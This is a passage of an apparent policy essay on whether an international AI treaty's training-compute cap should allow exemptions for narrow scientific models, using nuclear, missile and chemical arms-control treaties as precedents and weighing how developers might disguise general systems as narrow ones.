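| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 year | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^21 |
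| MIRI researcher, overall view | 20-fold | 0.8 years | 2.8 months | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| MIRI researcher, headline figure | 60-fold | 0.6 years | 2.0 months | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The genetics laboratory's run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP needs only k = 2, so the column for twice the compute applies. With a limit just high enough for that project, a developer who falsely claimed narrowness would gain between two and eight months. A drafter could therefore accept a small gap to allow the research and still keep most of the backstop.

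### How research restrictions change the calculation

All of these rates come from a world where thousands of researchers are free to improve AI methods. A treaty that also restricted their work would be meant to lower g. If it succeeded, the advantage from extra compute would last longer. A tenfold advantage would last 5.7 years at 1.5-fold progress a year, and more than 12 years at 1.2-fold. If progress stopped completely, honest developers would never catch up.

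Research restrictions and a uniform cap therefore reinforce each other. If a treaty fails to control research, lying about a system's purpose would bring only a brief advantage, but the cap would soon stop protecting anyone. Under a treaty that controls research well, an exemption from the cap is one of the few remaining ways to get a more capable system, so companies have a stronger motive to lie. Scher and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from limiting both compute and methods.

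A cap might slow progress in methods even without rules on research, because some methods help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. In results Epoch AI cites from the paper, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain by 2023, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data.

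If this pattern holds for larger runs, much of what looks like steady invention came from developers using a few good ideas at ever greater scale. A cap would stop them from doing that. The pattern would also mean that the formula understates what a liar gains, because new methods would work better at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^24. The evidence for such large runs is weak, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates their results only to 10^23.

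The same paper suggests that progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of average progress. With very little warning, a discovery of that size would eliminate most of the difference between the general cap and a tenfold higher limit, and make every model at the general cap more capable than the drafters had expected.

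### Lowering the cap to keep up

If a cap of 10^24 FLOP is lowered threefold a year to keep pace with better methods, it falls to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. General-purpose models at the cap would then be about as capable as those at the cap when it was first set. If the genetics laboratory still used its 30-billion-parameter design, it could train the model on about 200 billion DNA letters instead of the 11 trillion it wanted.

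The laboratory would lose little if the methods for DNA models had also improved 27-fold, but there is no reason to assume so, because rates of progress vary a great deal between fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to classify images as well as a well-known 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. If DNA models improved at that rate while the cap fell threefold a year, the laboratory's allowance after three years would be worth less than a fifth of its original value.

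Measuring a separate rate for every science would not be a reliable solution. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that estimates for image classifiers can differ about tenfold depending on whether researchers choose an easy or a difficult performance target. Laboratories that wanted a generous allowance would argue for the target that suited them.

A treaty could lower only the general cap and leave narrow systems at 10^24 FLOP. Progress in language models would then not tighten the limit on scientific systems, but narrow systems would end up with a higher limit that nobody chose. The two limits would start out equal, but the narrow limit would be three times the general cap after one year and 27 times after three. A company that successfully passed off a general system as narrow in the third year could use as much compute as the treaty allowed on its first day, with three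 years of better methods.

Faster progress would make lowering the cap unworkable. If progress were sixfold a year, the cap would fall below the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold within three years, so developers could exceed it with runs they don't have to report. At sixtyfold a year, it would fall to a level that 16 H100s could reach in about five minutes. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if possible. This is one of their main reasons for proposing restrictions on research.

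Heim and Koessler give other reasons for caution. They think a threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society may also get better at coping with capable models. A lower threshold covers more small developers, who can least afford to comply. Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, assuming developers are free to train them, as they are under the EU's rules. Under a ban, the growing demand to train such models would lead to applications for exceptions and give some developers a reason to cheat.

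### Whether compute tracks risk

The argument so far is based on the assumption that more training compute means more danger. Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, disputed this in a 2024 essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as saying that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted".

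Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based partly on her essay, divides the objection into two parts. First, compute is an unreliable guide to capability, because cleaner data, better designs and further training can all improve a model without much more compute. Second, capability is an unreliable guide to risk, which also depends on the data the model contains and how people use it. The primer lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

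These examples are weaker evidence against a compute cap than they appear. They compare models by parameter count, but a cap limits operations, and training a small model on a lot of data can take many operations. The models were also built by different teams using different methods, so the examples don't contradict the rule that, with the same methods, less compute generally produces a weaker model.

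Heim and Koessler's own paper offers stronger support for Hooker's objection. They cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. These techniques usually take about 1% as much compute as pre-training. A developer at the general cap could therefore gain about as much from post-training as from a tenfold higher limit, without falsely claiming that its system is narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that letting models do more computation on each question after training can also make them more capable, and no training cap counts that computation.

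Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They think a crude proxy is good enough for a first filter that picks out models for testing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that thresholds based on compute, capability and risk serve different functions and cannot replace one another. EU law follows this approach by letting a developer whose general-purpose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP show that the model poses no systemic risk.

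The reply works well for the EU's rules but less well for a ban. A filter's mistakes matter less because somebody examines the models it catches. A strict uniform cap has no such review, so the genetics laboratory's project ends. Heim and Koessler also advise that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. A ban is the strictest requirement, yet MIRI's cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. MIRI accepts this out of caution, because being wrong about superintelligence could be irreversible.

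The backstop argument can withstand much of Hooker's criticism because it does not need compute to measure risk accurately. It relies on a comparison within one company, which could probably use the same methods to build a system at least as capable with 10^25 FLOP as with 10^24. Her criticism does make it much harder to say how much more dangerous the 10^25 system would be, and a drafter needs to know that to judge whether the protection is worth the lost science.

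### How much compute a dangerous system needs

A uniform cap makes a difference only if D, the compute needed to train a dangerous system with the methods available at the time, lies between 10^24 and 10^25. Nobody knows D. If it is below 10^24, the general cap is already too high, and a developer can build the system without lying. If it is above 10^25, even a developer who lies successfully cannot build the system, and a tenfold higher limit would have been safe.

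D falls as methods improve. If it starts above both limits, it will reach the higher limit first and the general cap later, with a delay of ln k / ln g, as before. A uniform cap therefore gives about two years of extra safety if methods improve threefold a year, seven months if they improve sixtyfold, and perhaps a decade or more if research restrictions work well. Once D falls below the general cap, the cap is useless as a backstop.

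How likely D is to lie between the limits is a matter of judgement. Somebody who thought D equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 10^22 to 10^30 would give it a one-in-eight chance of falling between 10^24 and 10^25. Other, equally defensible bounds would change that answer. In its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, Epoch AI tries to estimate the compute needed for AI that would transform the economy. The framework gives an upper bound, so Epoch AI uses its judgement to adjust the results and put more weight on lower figures.

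The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison supports a low general cap and counts against letting anyone exceed it just because they declare a system narrow. But it gives no reason to think that the danger is more likely to begin just above 10^24 FLOP than just below it.

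One reader of the institute's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 could perform in 27 hours. If so, no treaty could enforce a low enough cap, and denying the genetics laboratory its larger run would not make anyone safer.

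## Arms-control limits that applied whatever the declared purpose

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of their nuclear weapon tests. The Soviet Union also set off nuclear explosions for engineering, for example to hollow out storage caverns in salt. Negotiators applied the weapons limit to each of these peaceful explosions too, and allowed a larger combined total for several explosions only if the other side could measure each one.

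Scher and colleagues cite the first of the resulting treaties as a precedent for their numerical cap. They do not use it to argue about narrow systems, so applying it to those systems is an inference. Later agreements on missiles and chemical weapons contain comparable limits, and a drafter can use all of these treaties to get some idea of the drawbacks of such a limit and how well it holds.

### One limit for weapons and engineering

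Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, but leaves peaceful explosions to a later agreement. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), the Soviets had insisted on the right to carry out large engineering projects that might need bigger explosions.

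On its own, the treaty would have let either side test a 500-kiloton warhead and call it excavation. Governments had reason to worry about such claims. India had called its first nuclear test, in May 1974, a peaceful explosion, but Raja Ramanna, a leader of the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

The second treaty, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), closed the gap by prohibiting any individual peaceful explosion above 150 kilotons. In *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 public summary, the White House explained that the limit was identical because it saw "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful nuclear device and that of a weapon.

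Purpose still mattered, because the treaty also prohibits any explosion without a peaceful application. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* describes an agreed statement that developing a new nuclear explosive does not count as peaceful, so such tests have to take place at the weapons test sites. The full statement, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes* (1993), also rules out adding instruments or procedures that relate only to weapons testing. A government that got a weapon test past these rules would still have had to stay under 150 kilotons.

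An AI treaty could include a similar rule about instruments. If a developer keeps testing a supposed DNA model on programming problems, the model's declared purpose is probably false.

The location of a nuclear explosion determined which treaty applied, so nobody had to judge its purpose. Under the 1974 protocol, every underground explosion at a designated test site counts as a weapon test, and every one elsewhere falls under the rules for peaceful explosions. Location is easy to check, and a government gained no extra yield per device by choosing one site over the other. An AI treaty could sort training runs by data centre in the same way, but a higher cap for data centres reserved for science would encourage false declarations.

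The Soviet Union asked for permission to conduct larger individual explosions but received only a clause promising to consider the question "at an appropriate time to be agreed", and the limit was never raised.

### Larger totals under observation

The 1976 treaty made one concession to large projects. A group explosion, in which devices go off within five seconds of one another along a chain of sites no more than 40 kilometres apart, can have a total yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, enough for ten devices at the 150-kiloton limit. That limit still applies to each device.

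Distant seismometers register only the total yield of a group of explosions, so a government could have hidden one large explosion among several small ones. For totals above 150 kilotons, the original protocol therefore gave the other side's observers the right to attend and to have sensors placed in each hole with the device. The sensors tracked the shock wave through the rock to measure each explosion's yield. Observers could also visit places within 10 kilometres to check that the surroundings fitted the stated purpose. Above 500 kilotons, they could set up seismic stations around the site.

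The AI equivalent would be a programme of ten models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, in which inspectors confirmed that the runs were separate. Ten explosions cannot be combined afterwards into a bigger one, but a developer can continue training from another model's parameters or train on its output. Inspectors would therefore have to track what passed between the runs as well as count the operations in each.

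The negotiators also found a way to let foreign observers measure a nuclear device without learning how it worked. The observers could not look inside the canister or read design documents. If they brought their own measuring equipment, they had to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose which set they would use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion. The host could presumably take the spare apart to look for spying devices, and the observers could still trust the set they used because they had supplied it. Owners of AI chips also fear espionage, and a similar arrangement might make monitoring devices more acceptable to them.

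In an emergency, a government could give less notice of an explosion, but only if the total yield did not exceed 100 kilotons. An AI treaty could likewise allow faster review of urgent medical projects without raising the cap.

### Sixteen years to ratification

The limits in both treaties were to apply from 31 March 1976, but neither treaty entered into force until 11 December 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, President Carter sought a ban on all tests instead of pursuing the two treaties. President Reagan rejected them because of doubts about verification, and his administration began negotiating new protocols in 1987.

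The original verification terms were weakest for single explosions. They guaranteed observers access only to groups of explosions with a combined yield above 150 kilotons, and a single explosion could not legally exceed that limit. American analysts had to estimate the yield of a single Soviet explosion from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union, and the strength of those waves depends on the rock as well as the explosion. The 1990 protocol gave observers access at much lower yields.

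| Planned yield of a peaceful explosion | Access under the 1976 protocol | Access under the 1990 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 kilotons | None | None |
| Over 35, up to 50 | None | On-site inspection |
| Over 50, up to 100 | None | Shock-wave measurement or on-site inspection |
| Over 100, up to 150 | Observers, if both governments agree | Shock-wave measurement or on-site inspection |
| Groups over 150 in total | Observers and shock-wave measurement of each device; seismic stations as well over 500 | Shock-wave measurement of each device and seismic stations, under procedures agreed in advance |

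The lower thresholds served mainly to protect the 150-kiloton limit. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered how the Soviet Union might hide a 300-kiloton explosion in a huge underground cavity, which would muffle the seismic signal. To escape notice under the old rules, the cavity only had to halve the apparent yield, but under the new rules it had to reduce the yield almost ninefold, to near 35 kilotons, or inspectors would have a right to visit. The committee expected the digging to take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

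The MIRI draft's two thresholds could work together in a similar way. To keep a run of more than 10^24 FLOP entirely away from inspectors, a developer has to make it look smaller than 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap.

The limit seems to have held even before ratification. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976. It found the record consistent with full compliance or a few slight violations, and doubted that such violations served a military purpose. American suspicions seem to have come partly from measurement error, because estimates of past Soviet yields fell as analysts learned more about the geology of the test sites. Wrong guesses about chip utilisation could cause similar false alarms under a compute cap.

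### What became of peaceful explosions

Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, counts 122 explosions in the Soviet programme between 1965 and 1988, for 13 applications. The largest device had a yield of 140 kilotons, and the vast majority were between 2 and 20, so no device exceeded the limit, even before it existed. The programme used 128 devices, so group explosions must have been rare and the elaborate rules for them had little practical effect.

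American engineers found the technology less useful. By 1976 they had found no application that was both technically feasible and economically worthwhile, and they had run no experiments for several years.

The uniform limit therefore ruled out projects that Soviet planners hoped for, but little that anyone was already doing. It is a poor guide to what the genetics laboratory would lose, because a typical Soviet explosion used between 1% and 13% of the permitted yield, whereas Evo 2 used more than twice the compute that the MIRI draft permits. In this respect the nuclear limit is more like Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, which is far above the needs of any known biology model.

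*Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2015) describes the next treaty, which would ban every nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has still not entered into force. If a ban on all other nuclear explosions exempted engineering, that exemption would be the only lawful way to set off a nuclear device, and so an obvious cover for weapon tests. The White House had seen this problem in 1976, when it left open whether any rules for peaceful explosions could be compatible with a complete test ban.

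The 1996 treaty lets a future review conference consider permitting peaceful explosions, but every party present would have to agree, and the parties would then have to amend the treaty to rule out any military benefit. That is a much higher bar than the MIRI draft sets for an exemption.

### Missiles and chemicals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. They also gave up conventional missiles that China, which never joined the treaty, could still build.

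The INF Treaty's limit on missile range held for roughly two decades. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres. Russia denied it and later put the missile's range at 480 kilometres, so the two countries disputed the measurement even though the treaty limited a measurable quantity. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The INF Treaty also had some exemptions based on purpose, including for missiles built solely to intercept objects in the air or in space and for certain research rockets. Russia answered the American accusation by complaining about American missile-defence launchers and the target missiles used to test interceptors. So the few activities that received special treatment led to disputes, even in a treaty that mostly ignored purpose.

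New START, in force from 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Every warhead on a deployed long-range ballistic missile counted toward the limit, including conventional ones. American planners had wanted to put some conventional warheads on such missiles to hit distant targets quickly. The treaty did not forbid this, but each one would have left the United States allowed one fewer nuclear warhead. Both countries met the limit by the treaty's deadline of February 2018 and declared totals below it until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

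New START's rules for bombers were more lenient. A heavy bomber stopped counting toward the treaty's limits once its owner converted it so it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, a physical change the other side could inspect. Developers have no equally lasting way to make an AI model narrow. Somebody can always train a DNA model further on ordinary text, though the MIRI draft would limit the amount of further training.

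Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals that have a few legitimate uses, such as sarin and sulfur mustard. A country may have them for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but whatever the purpose, it may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. These limits hinder very little legitimate work, since doctors who treat cancer with a nitrogen mustard need only milligrams per patient, and defence laboratories can test gas masks with small samples.

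No country is known to have built an arsenal under cover of this allowance. But the convention has not ended chemical attacks, and a ceiling on declared stocks cannot stop a government that keeps secret ones. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for a 2017 sarin attack, more than three years after Syria joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a higher limit for permitted purposes, one tonne, than for weapons, where the limit is zero. This works because a tonne, though enough to kill a great many people, is tiny beside a military stockpile such as the roughly 40,000 tonnes Russia declared. The convention is as much a precedent for a higher limit on narrow AI systems as for a uniform cap, provided that the higher limit is still too low to create the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. Chemists could judge what limit was low enough for nerve agents, but nobody knows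 how much compute a superintelligence would take.

### How well the comparison holds

Instruments in other countries can detect a large underground explosion, and radar and satellites can detect a missile's range during a test. A training run mostly uses electricity and produces heat, like any other work in a data centre. A compute cap would therefore need inspectors and instruments inside data centres from the beginning, whereas the nuclear limit could operate for 14 years on measurements from outside, though with some suspicion. Even for explosions, the Senate committee was satisfied only once American equipment could measure the shock wave from as close as 35 feet.

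Large explosions were also rare enough for two governments to notify each other of each one 180 days ahead. The Soviet programme averaged about five peaceful explosions a year, most of them too small to need that much notice. AI inspectors would have to deal with many more runs, by companies and universities as well as governments.

A government also had less to gain from breaking the nuclear yield limit. The committee noted that most testing needs could be met below 150 kilotons and that the Soviet Union relied on proven weapon designs. The MIRI cap is below the training compute of today's leading models, so a developer who broke it might gain a great deal. The yield limit's good record is therefore weak evidence that governments would respect a low compute cap.

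Senator John Glenn, in remarks attached to the committee's report, backed a plan to lower the test limit from 150 kilotons to about 15 and eventually to one. Each reduction would come only after the two countries had shown that they could monitor it. Drafters of an AI treaty might not be able to wait that long. A 150-kiloton explosion does as much damage now as it did in 1976, but better training methods make a fixed amount of compute more dangerous, which could force drafters to lower the cap before inspectors were able to enforce the new one.

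The argument from technology applies only partly to AI. A peaceful nuclear device was dangerous even when its owner was honest, because it was also a working bomb, whereas an honestly declared DNA model brings superintelligence little closer. The MIRI draft also lets inspectors examine the code and data of any large run, while the 1976 protocol barred observers from seeing inside the nuclear device. If inspectors can use that access to recognise a language model disguised as a genomic one, the American case for a single limit is much weaker for AI.

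## Permitting larger training runs for narrow systems

Suppose the genetics laboratory wants to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion DNA letters. The run would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the cap in the MIRI draft and a little over twice the compute used for Evo 2. A treaty could let officials authorise this one run, set a higher limit for all genomic models, or have the laboratory take its data to an international facility that is the only site allowed to run jobs of that size.

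Each route still requires someone to verify the total compute. The routes differ in what else inspectors have to establish and in how much training a single mistake could wrongly permit.

### Three routes past the cap

With case-by-case authorisation, officials see the code and data for a particular training run before they decide whether to allow it. A laboratory that wants to cheat has to deceive officials who can ask for more documents, and the officials can attach conditions that suit the project. The drawbacks are that the process causes delay and that the laboratory can't predict the decision when it raises money.

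The treaty also has to settle whether developers must prove that a system is narrow or regulators must prove that it isn't. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a set of policy recommendations, argues that developers of powerful systems should have to supply evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do, so that regulators don't have to find evidence of danger. The recommendation is meant for general-purpose systems, but applied to the genetics laboratory it would require evidence that a very large DNA model can still only handle DNA. The laboratory could train small versions on the same kind of data, at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and test each one for abilities outside biology. Training both would add about 2% to the project's compute, but the tests could miss an ability that appears only at full size.

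A fixed higher limit for a whole class would replace these judgements with a definition. A weather class, for example, might cover models whose inputs and outputs are only measurements of the atmosphere, oceans and land. Inspectors would check the inputs and outputs, without having to predict what else the model might learn to do. Weather suits this approach because many forecasting models learn from public archives, so inspectors could compare the declared data with their own copy. They could not do this with patients' DNA, which hospitals have to keep private.

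A class limit is weak because everyone can read its definition. A government that wants to cheat can spend years looking for a general system that satisfies the wording, then use the same loophole in every run. Scher and colleagues would let officials pause a whole class of training runs as well as a single one, which would help once somebody noticed the cheating but would also stop every honest forecaster's runs.

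Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the shared facility in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP. They expect it to begin with narrow scientific systems, such as ones that extend AlphaFold or search for a cancer cure, and to move on to general-purpose systems only if its work proves safe enough. In some versions, outside researchers could use its computers remotely through a "compute bank", whose staff would monitor what they ran.

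Any run above 10^24 FLOP outside the facility would be illegal whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors there would still have a simple, uniform cap to enforce. Inside, purpose would be judged by the facility's staff, who control the chips, load the data and decide what leaves the building. A facility with 10,000 H100s would have enough capacity for biology. At 50% utilisation, it could finish the laboratory's run in about 12 days using 16-bit numbers, or roughly 30 such runs a year, and only two biology models on record exceed the cap.

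The same chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the host government seized the facility, it could train a general-purpose model with more than 150 times the compute the cap allows. Hausenloy and colleagues want a politically neutral location, such as Singapore. They would also isolate the computers from the internet, monitor the scientists' private lives, back non-disclosure agreements with the threat of prison, and bar staff from similar projects after they leave. Geneticists make their careers by publishing, so few would welcome those terms. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralisation could slow research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would make security harder.

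| Route | Who decides | What inspectors must establish besides the total | What one mistake lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case authorisation | Officials, for each run | Whether this code and data will produce only a narrow model | One run |
| Higher limit for a class | The treaty's drafters, in advance | Whether the run fits the definition | Every run that repeats the trick |
| Shared facility | The facility's managers | Outside, nothing more; inside, what each job is for and what may leave | Anything the facility's chips can train |

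The laboratory needs one large model, so a larger allowance for a series of capped runs would not help it. American and Soviet negotiators made this kind of allowance for group explosions.

### One application, step by step

The MIRI draft has the most detailed approval procedure of the proposals. An application would start with the laboratory's own government, because the draft makes states responsible for reporting training runs. If that government has no interest in genomics, the application might not go any further.

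The run needs two permissions. The technical body has to grant a carve-out under paragraph 4 of Article IV, which the United States or China can veto. Paragraph 2 also requires inspectors to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, presumably including runs with a carve-out, although Scher and colleagues don't explain how the two paragraphs fit together. If so, each government has two chances to refuse.

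Before training starts, the government gives the technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Its officials can ask for any further documents. They examine the data under supervision, at the training site or through a secure connection, and the laboratory logs what they look at and prevents them from copying it. At one byte per letter, the 16.7 trillion letters would fill about 17 terabytes, so software could scan all of them within days. If a hospital refused to show its patients' DNA to foreign officials, the technical body could reject the application for that reason alone.

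Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist. The whitelist could be a bigger obstacle for scientists than the cap. Evo 2 already departed from the standard transformer, and a successor might need a newer method. The laboratory would have to persuade the technical body to add it, and either government could veto the addition. A carve-out can lift the compute limit, but the draft doesn't mention lifting the restriction on methods.

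Inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present at the data centre and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline and doesn't require them to give reasons. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

On 2,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, the training run would last about 58 days. The laboratory could make small changes that the technical body had approved in advance, such as adjusting the parameters more slowly towards the end, but would have to report each one. The technical body could ask for checkpoints at any time. If it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could order a pause until it judged the run safe.

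Scher and colleagues don't say when officials should examine the checkpoints, but the eleventh day seems a good time, because the run would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary cap, on the twelfth. If inspectors found that the model could write English, they could stop the run before it exceeded the cap that applies to everyone else. A permit with this condition would preserve part of the backstop.

The test would fail if the developer saved the text for the last month of training. Inspectors would therefore have to make the developer train on its data in random order and confirm that it did so. They would also have to act quickly, because each extra day of training adds about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Miotti wants regulators to practice halting a training run and measure how long it takes, and such drills would be useful here too.

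After training, the laboratory hands over the final model if the technical body asks for it. Under Article XIII, officials can test the model in a monitored facility, partly to learn whether the treaty's thresholds need to change. Other governments can receive a summary of the results but don't get access to the model. Article IV puts no conditions on publishing the model, so the laboratory could apparently release the parameters publicly, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2.

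### Where the procedure could fail

The draft never defines a narrow system, so an exemption depends on the director-general's view of what is safe. An American official might see the genomic model as a medical tool, while a Chinese official might see it as a tool for designing viruses. The grounds for a pause are equally open to interpretation. One inspector could reasonably worry about in-context learning like Evo 2's, while another could call it a curiosity in a model that still reads only DNA.

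Article XI's dispute process requires a government that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and respond fully within five days. If that fails, the executive council can intervene, but it decides by consensus, so nobody can break a tie between the United States and China. If training continued during the five days, the laboratory would add 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP to the model.

Either government could also veto the other's project for commercial or diplomatic reasons. If both had projects waiting, they could instead agree to approve each other's, allowing a doubtful run to go ahead, though Scher and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. A drafter could require written technical reasons for every decision, including approvals. A laboratory in a third country would be worse off than one in the United States or China, since its government has no veto and the technical body passes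 what it learns to both Washington and Beijing.

Mixed training data is harder to deal with because honest laboratories have reasons to use it. Written descriptions of what each gene does, or notes on patients' symptoms, could make a genomic model more useful to doctors. The amount matters a great deal in a run this large:

compute spent on text = share of tokens that are text × total compute

If 1% of the tokens were text, the run would use 5 × 10^22 FLOP on them, which would need only ordinary approval as a separate run. At 20% it would use 10^24 FLOP on text, the most the general cap allows a laboratory that openly applies to train a language model. A cautious permit would therefore set the share well below 20%. Inspectors with access to all the data could easily measure the share of text if the laboratory hadn't disguised it.

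A developer could disguise English text as DNA by rewriting it in DNA's four letters, but training on it would take much more computation. Each DNA letter holds only two bits, so a typical text token of four characters would become 16 letters, and a model that read one letter at a time would need roughly 16 times as many operations to process the same text. A more efficient code would reduce that factor, but the disguise would probably still use up much of the fivefold gain from the permit. The hidden text would also have different statistical patterns from real DNA, unless the developer scrambled it so thoroughly that the model couldn't learn from it either. Inspectors could further discourage the disguise by requiring single-letter tokens. None of the proposals discusses this kind of disguise, and nobody seems to have tested how well such checks would work against a determined government.

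The laboratory could also build a genuine DNA model and later retrain it on ordinary text, but the draft's limit on post-training helps guard against this. With 10^23 FLOP, the laboratory could train its 50-billion-parameter model on about 330 billion tokens of text, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. But the laboratory could get permission to train a new language model from scratch with ten times as much compute, so retraining the DNA model would be worthwhile only if what it had learned from DNA gave it a large head start with English. Some general skill at handling sequences might carry over, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

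This protection would weaken if a drafter resolved the draft's inconsistency about post-training by applying the lower limit only to models that predate the agreement. The retraining limit for the laboratory's new model would then rise to 10^24 FLOP, or 3.3 trillion tokens. That much retraining, on top of the DNA training, would make the model a much more promising route to a general system. The lower limit should therefore still apply to any model that has had a carve-out, even if other new models get the higher one.

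Somebody also has to watch what the laboratory does next. Scher suggests placing auditors inside some organisations, much as American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, although he says he isn't sure this would work. The draft allows American and Chinese auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, which could include a laboratory with a very large transformer. But auditors in the laboratory couldn't watch everyone who had downloaded a published model, who could each train it on 33 billion tokens without reaching the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires approval.

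### The extra work and the cost of a mistake

*Keep the Future Human* argues for "hard limits, and as unambiguous as possible", so that governments can verify and enforce them. An exemption for narrow systems makes the limits less clear. How much work it adds for inspectors depends on what they already do.

In the MIRI draft, officials already examine the code and data of any run above 10^22 FLOP. Under the notes on Article XIII, they could also check whether the data would train a model for dangerous tasks, and test for unexpected behaviour. For the larger run, they would also have to decide on the carve-out, measure how much of the data isn't DNA, and probably test more often. This would add real work, but only for a few projects a year, and it wouldn't require any new right of access.

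Under the consortium proposal, by contrast, cloud companies would block large runs. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new monitoring within each country because the companies already track how much computing their customers use. The companies can do that without seeing any training data. If such a treaty let weather models exceed the cap outside the consortium, someone would have to create a new system for inspecting data and code. The simplicity argument is therefore much stronger for a treaty that only counts compute than for the MIRI draft.

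The harm from a mistaken classification also counts against the exemption, even when the extra work is small. Below the cap, an inspector who mistakes a language model for a genomic one does limited harm, since the developer could have openly asked to train a language model of the same size. Above the cap, the same mistake gives the developer five times as much compute as its honest rivals. That is a lead of about 18 months at the low estimate of progress (threefold a year) and about five months at the high estimate (sixtyfold), or longer if the treaty succeeds in slowing research.

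Applicants would also have more reason to lie about a system's purpose if doing so could get them an exemption above the cap. Developers can get a language model below the cap approved without lying, so most of their declarations would probably be honest. The applicants for exemptions would include everyone willing to lie to get one. An inspection that is adequate for medium-sized runs might therefore be inadequate for the largest ones, even if inspectors looked at the same documents.

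### The objection to an exempt consortium

Miotti's draft treaty doesn't exempt any institution from the cap, including the agency it calls on states to negotiate for studying how to control powerful AI. *Taking control*, his policy paper from the same year, instead prohibits development above the cap everywhere "except within MAGIC".

A reader of the draft treaty thought this exception was a very bad idea. In this reader's view, a cap is justified because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, whether they are a company, an army or an international organisation. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either. The reader also argued that people can accept a rule with no exceptions, even for curing cancer,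 because they understand that the alternative might kill them. They are much less likely to accept that something is too dangerous for them but fine for a group that considers itself more responsible.

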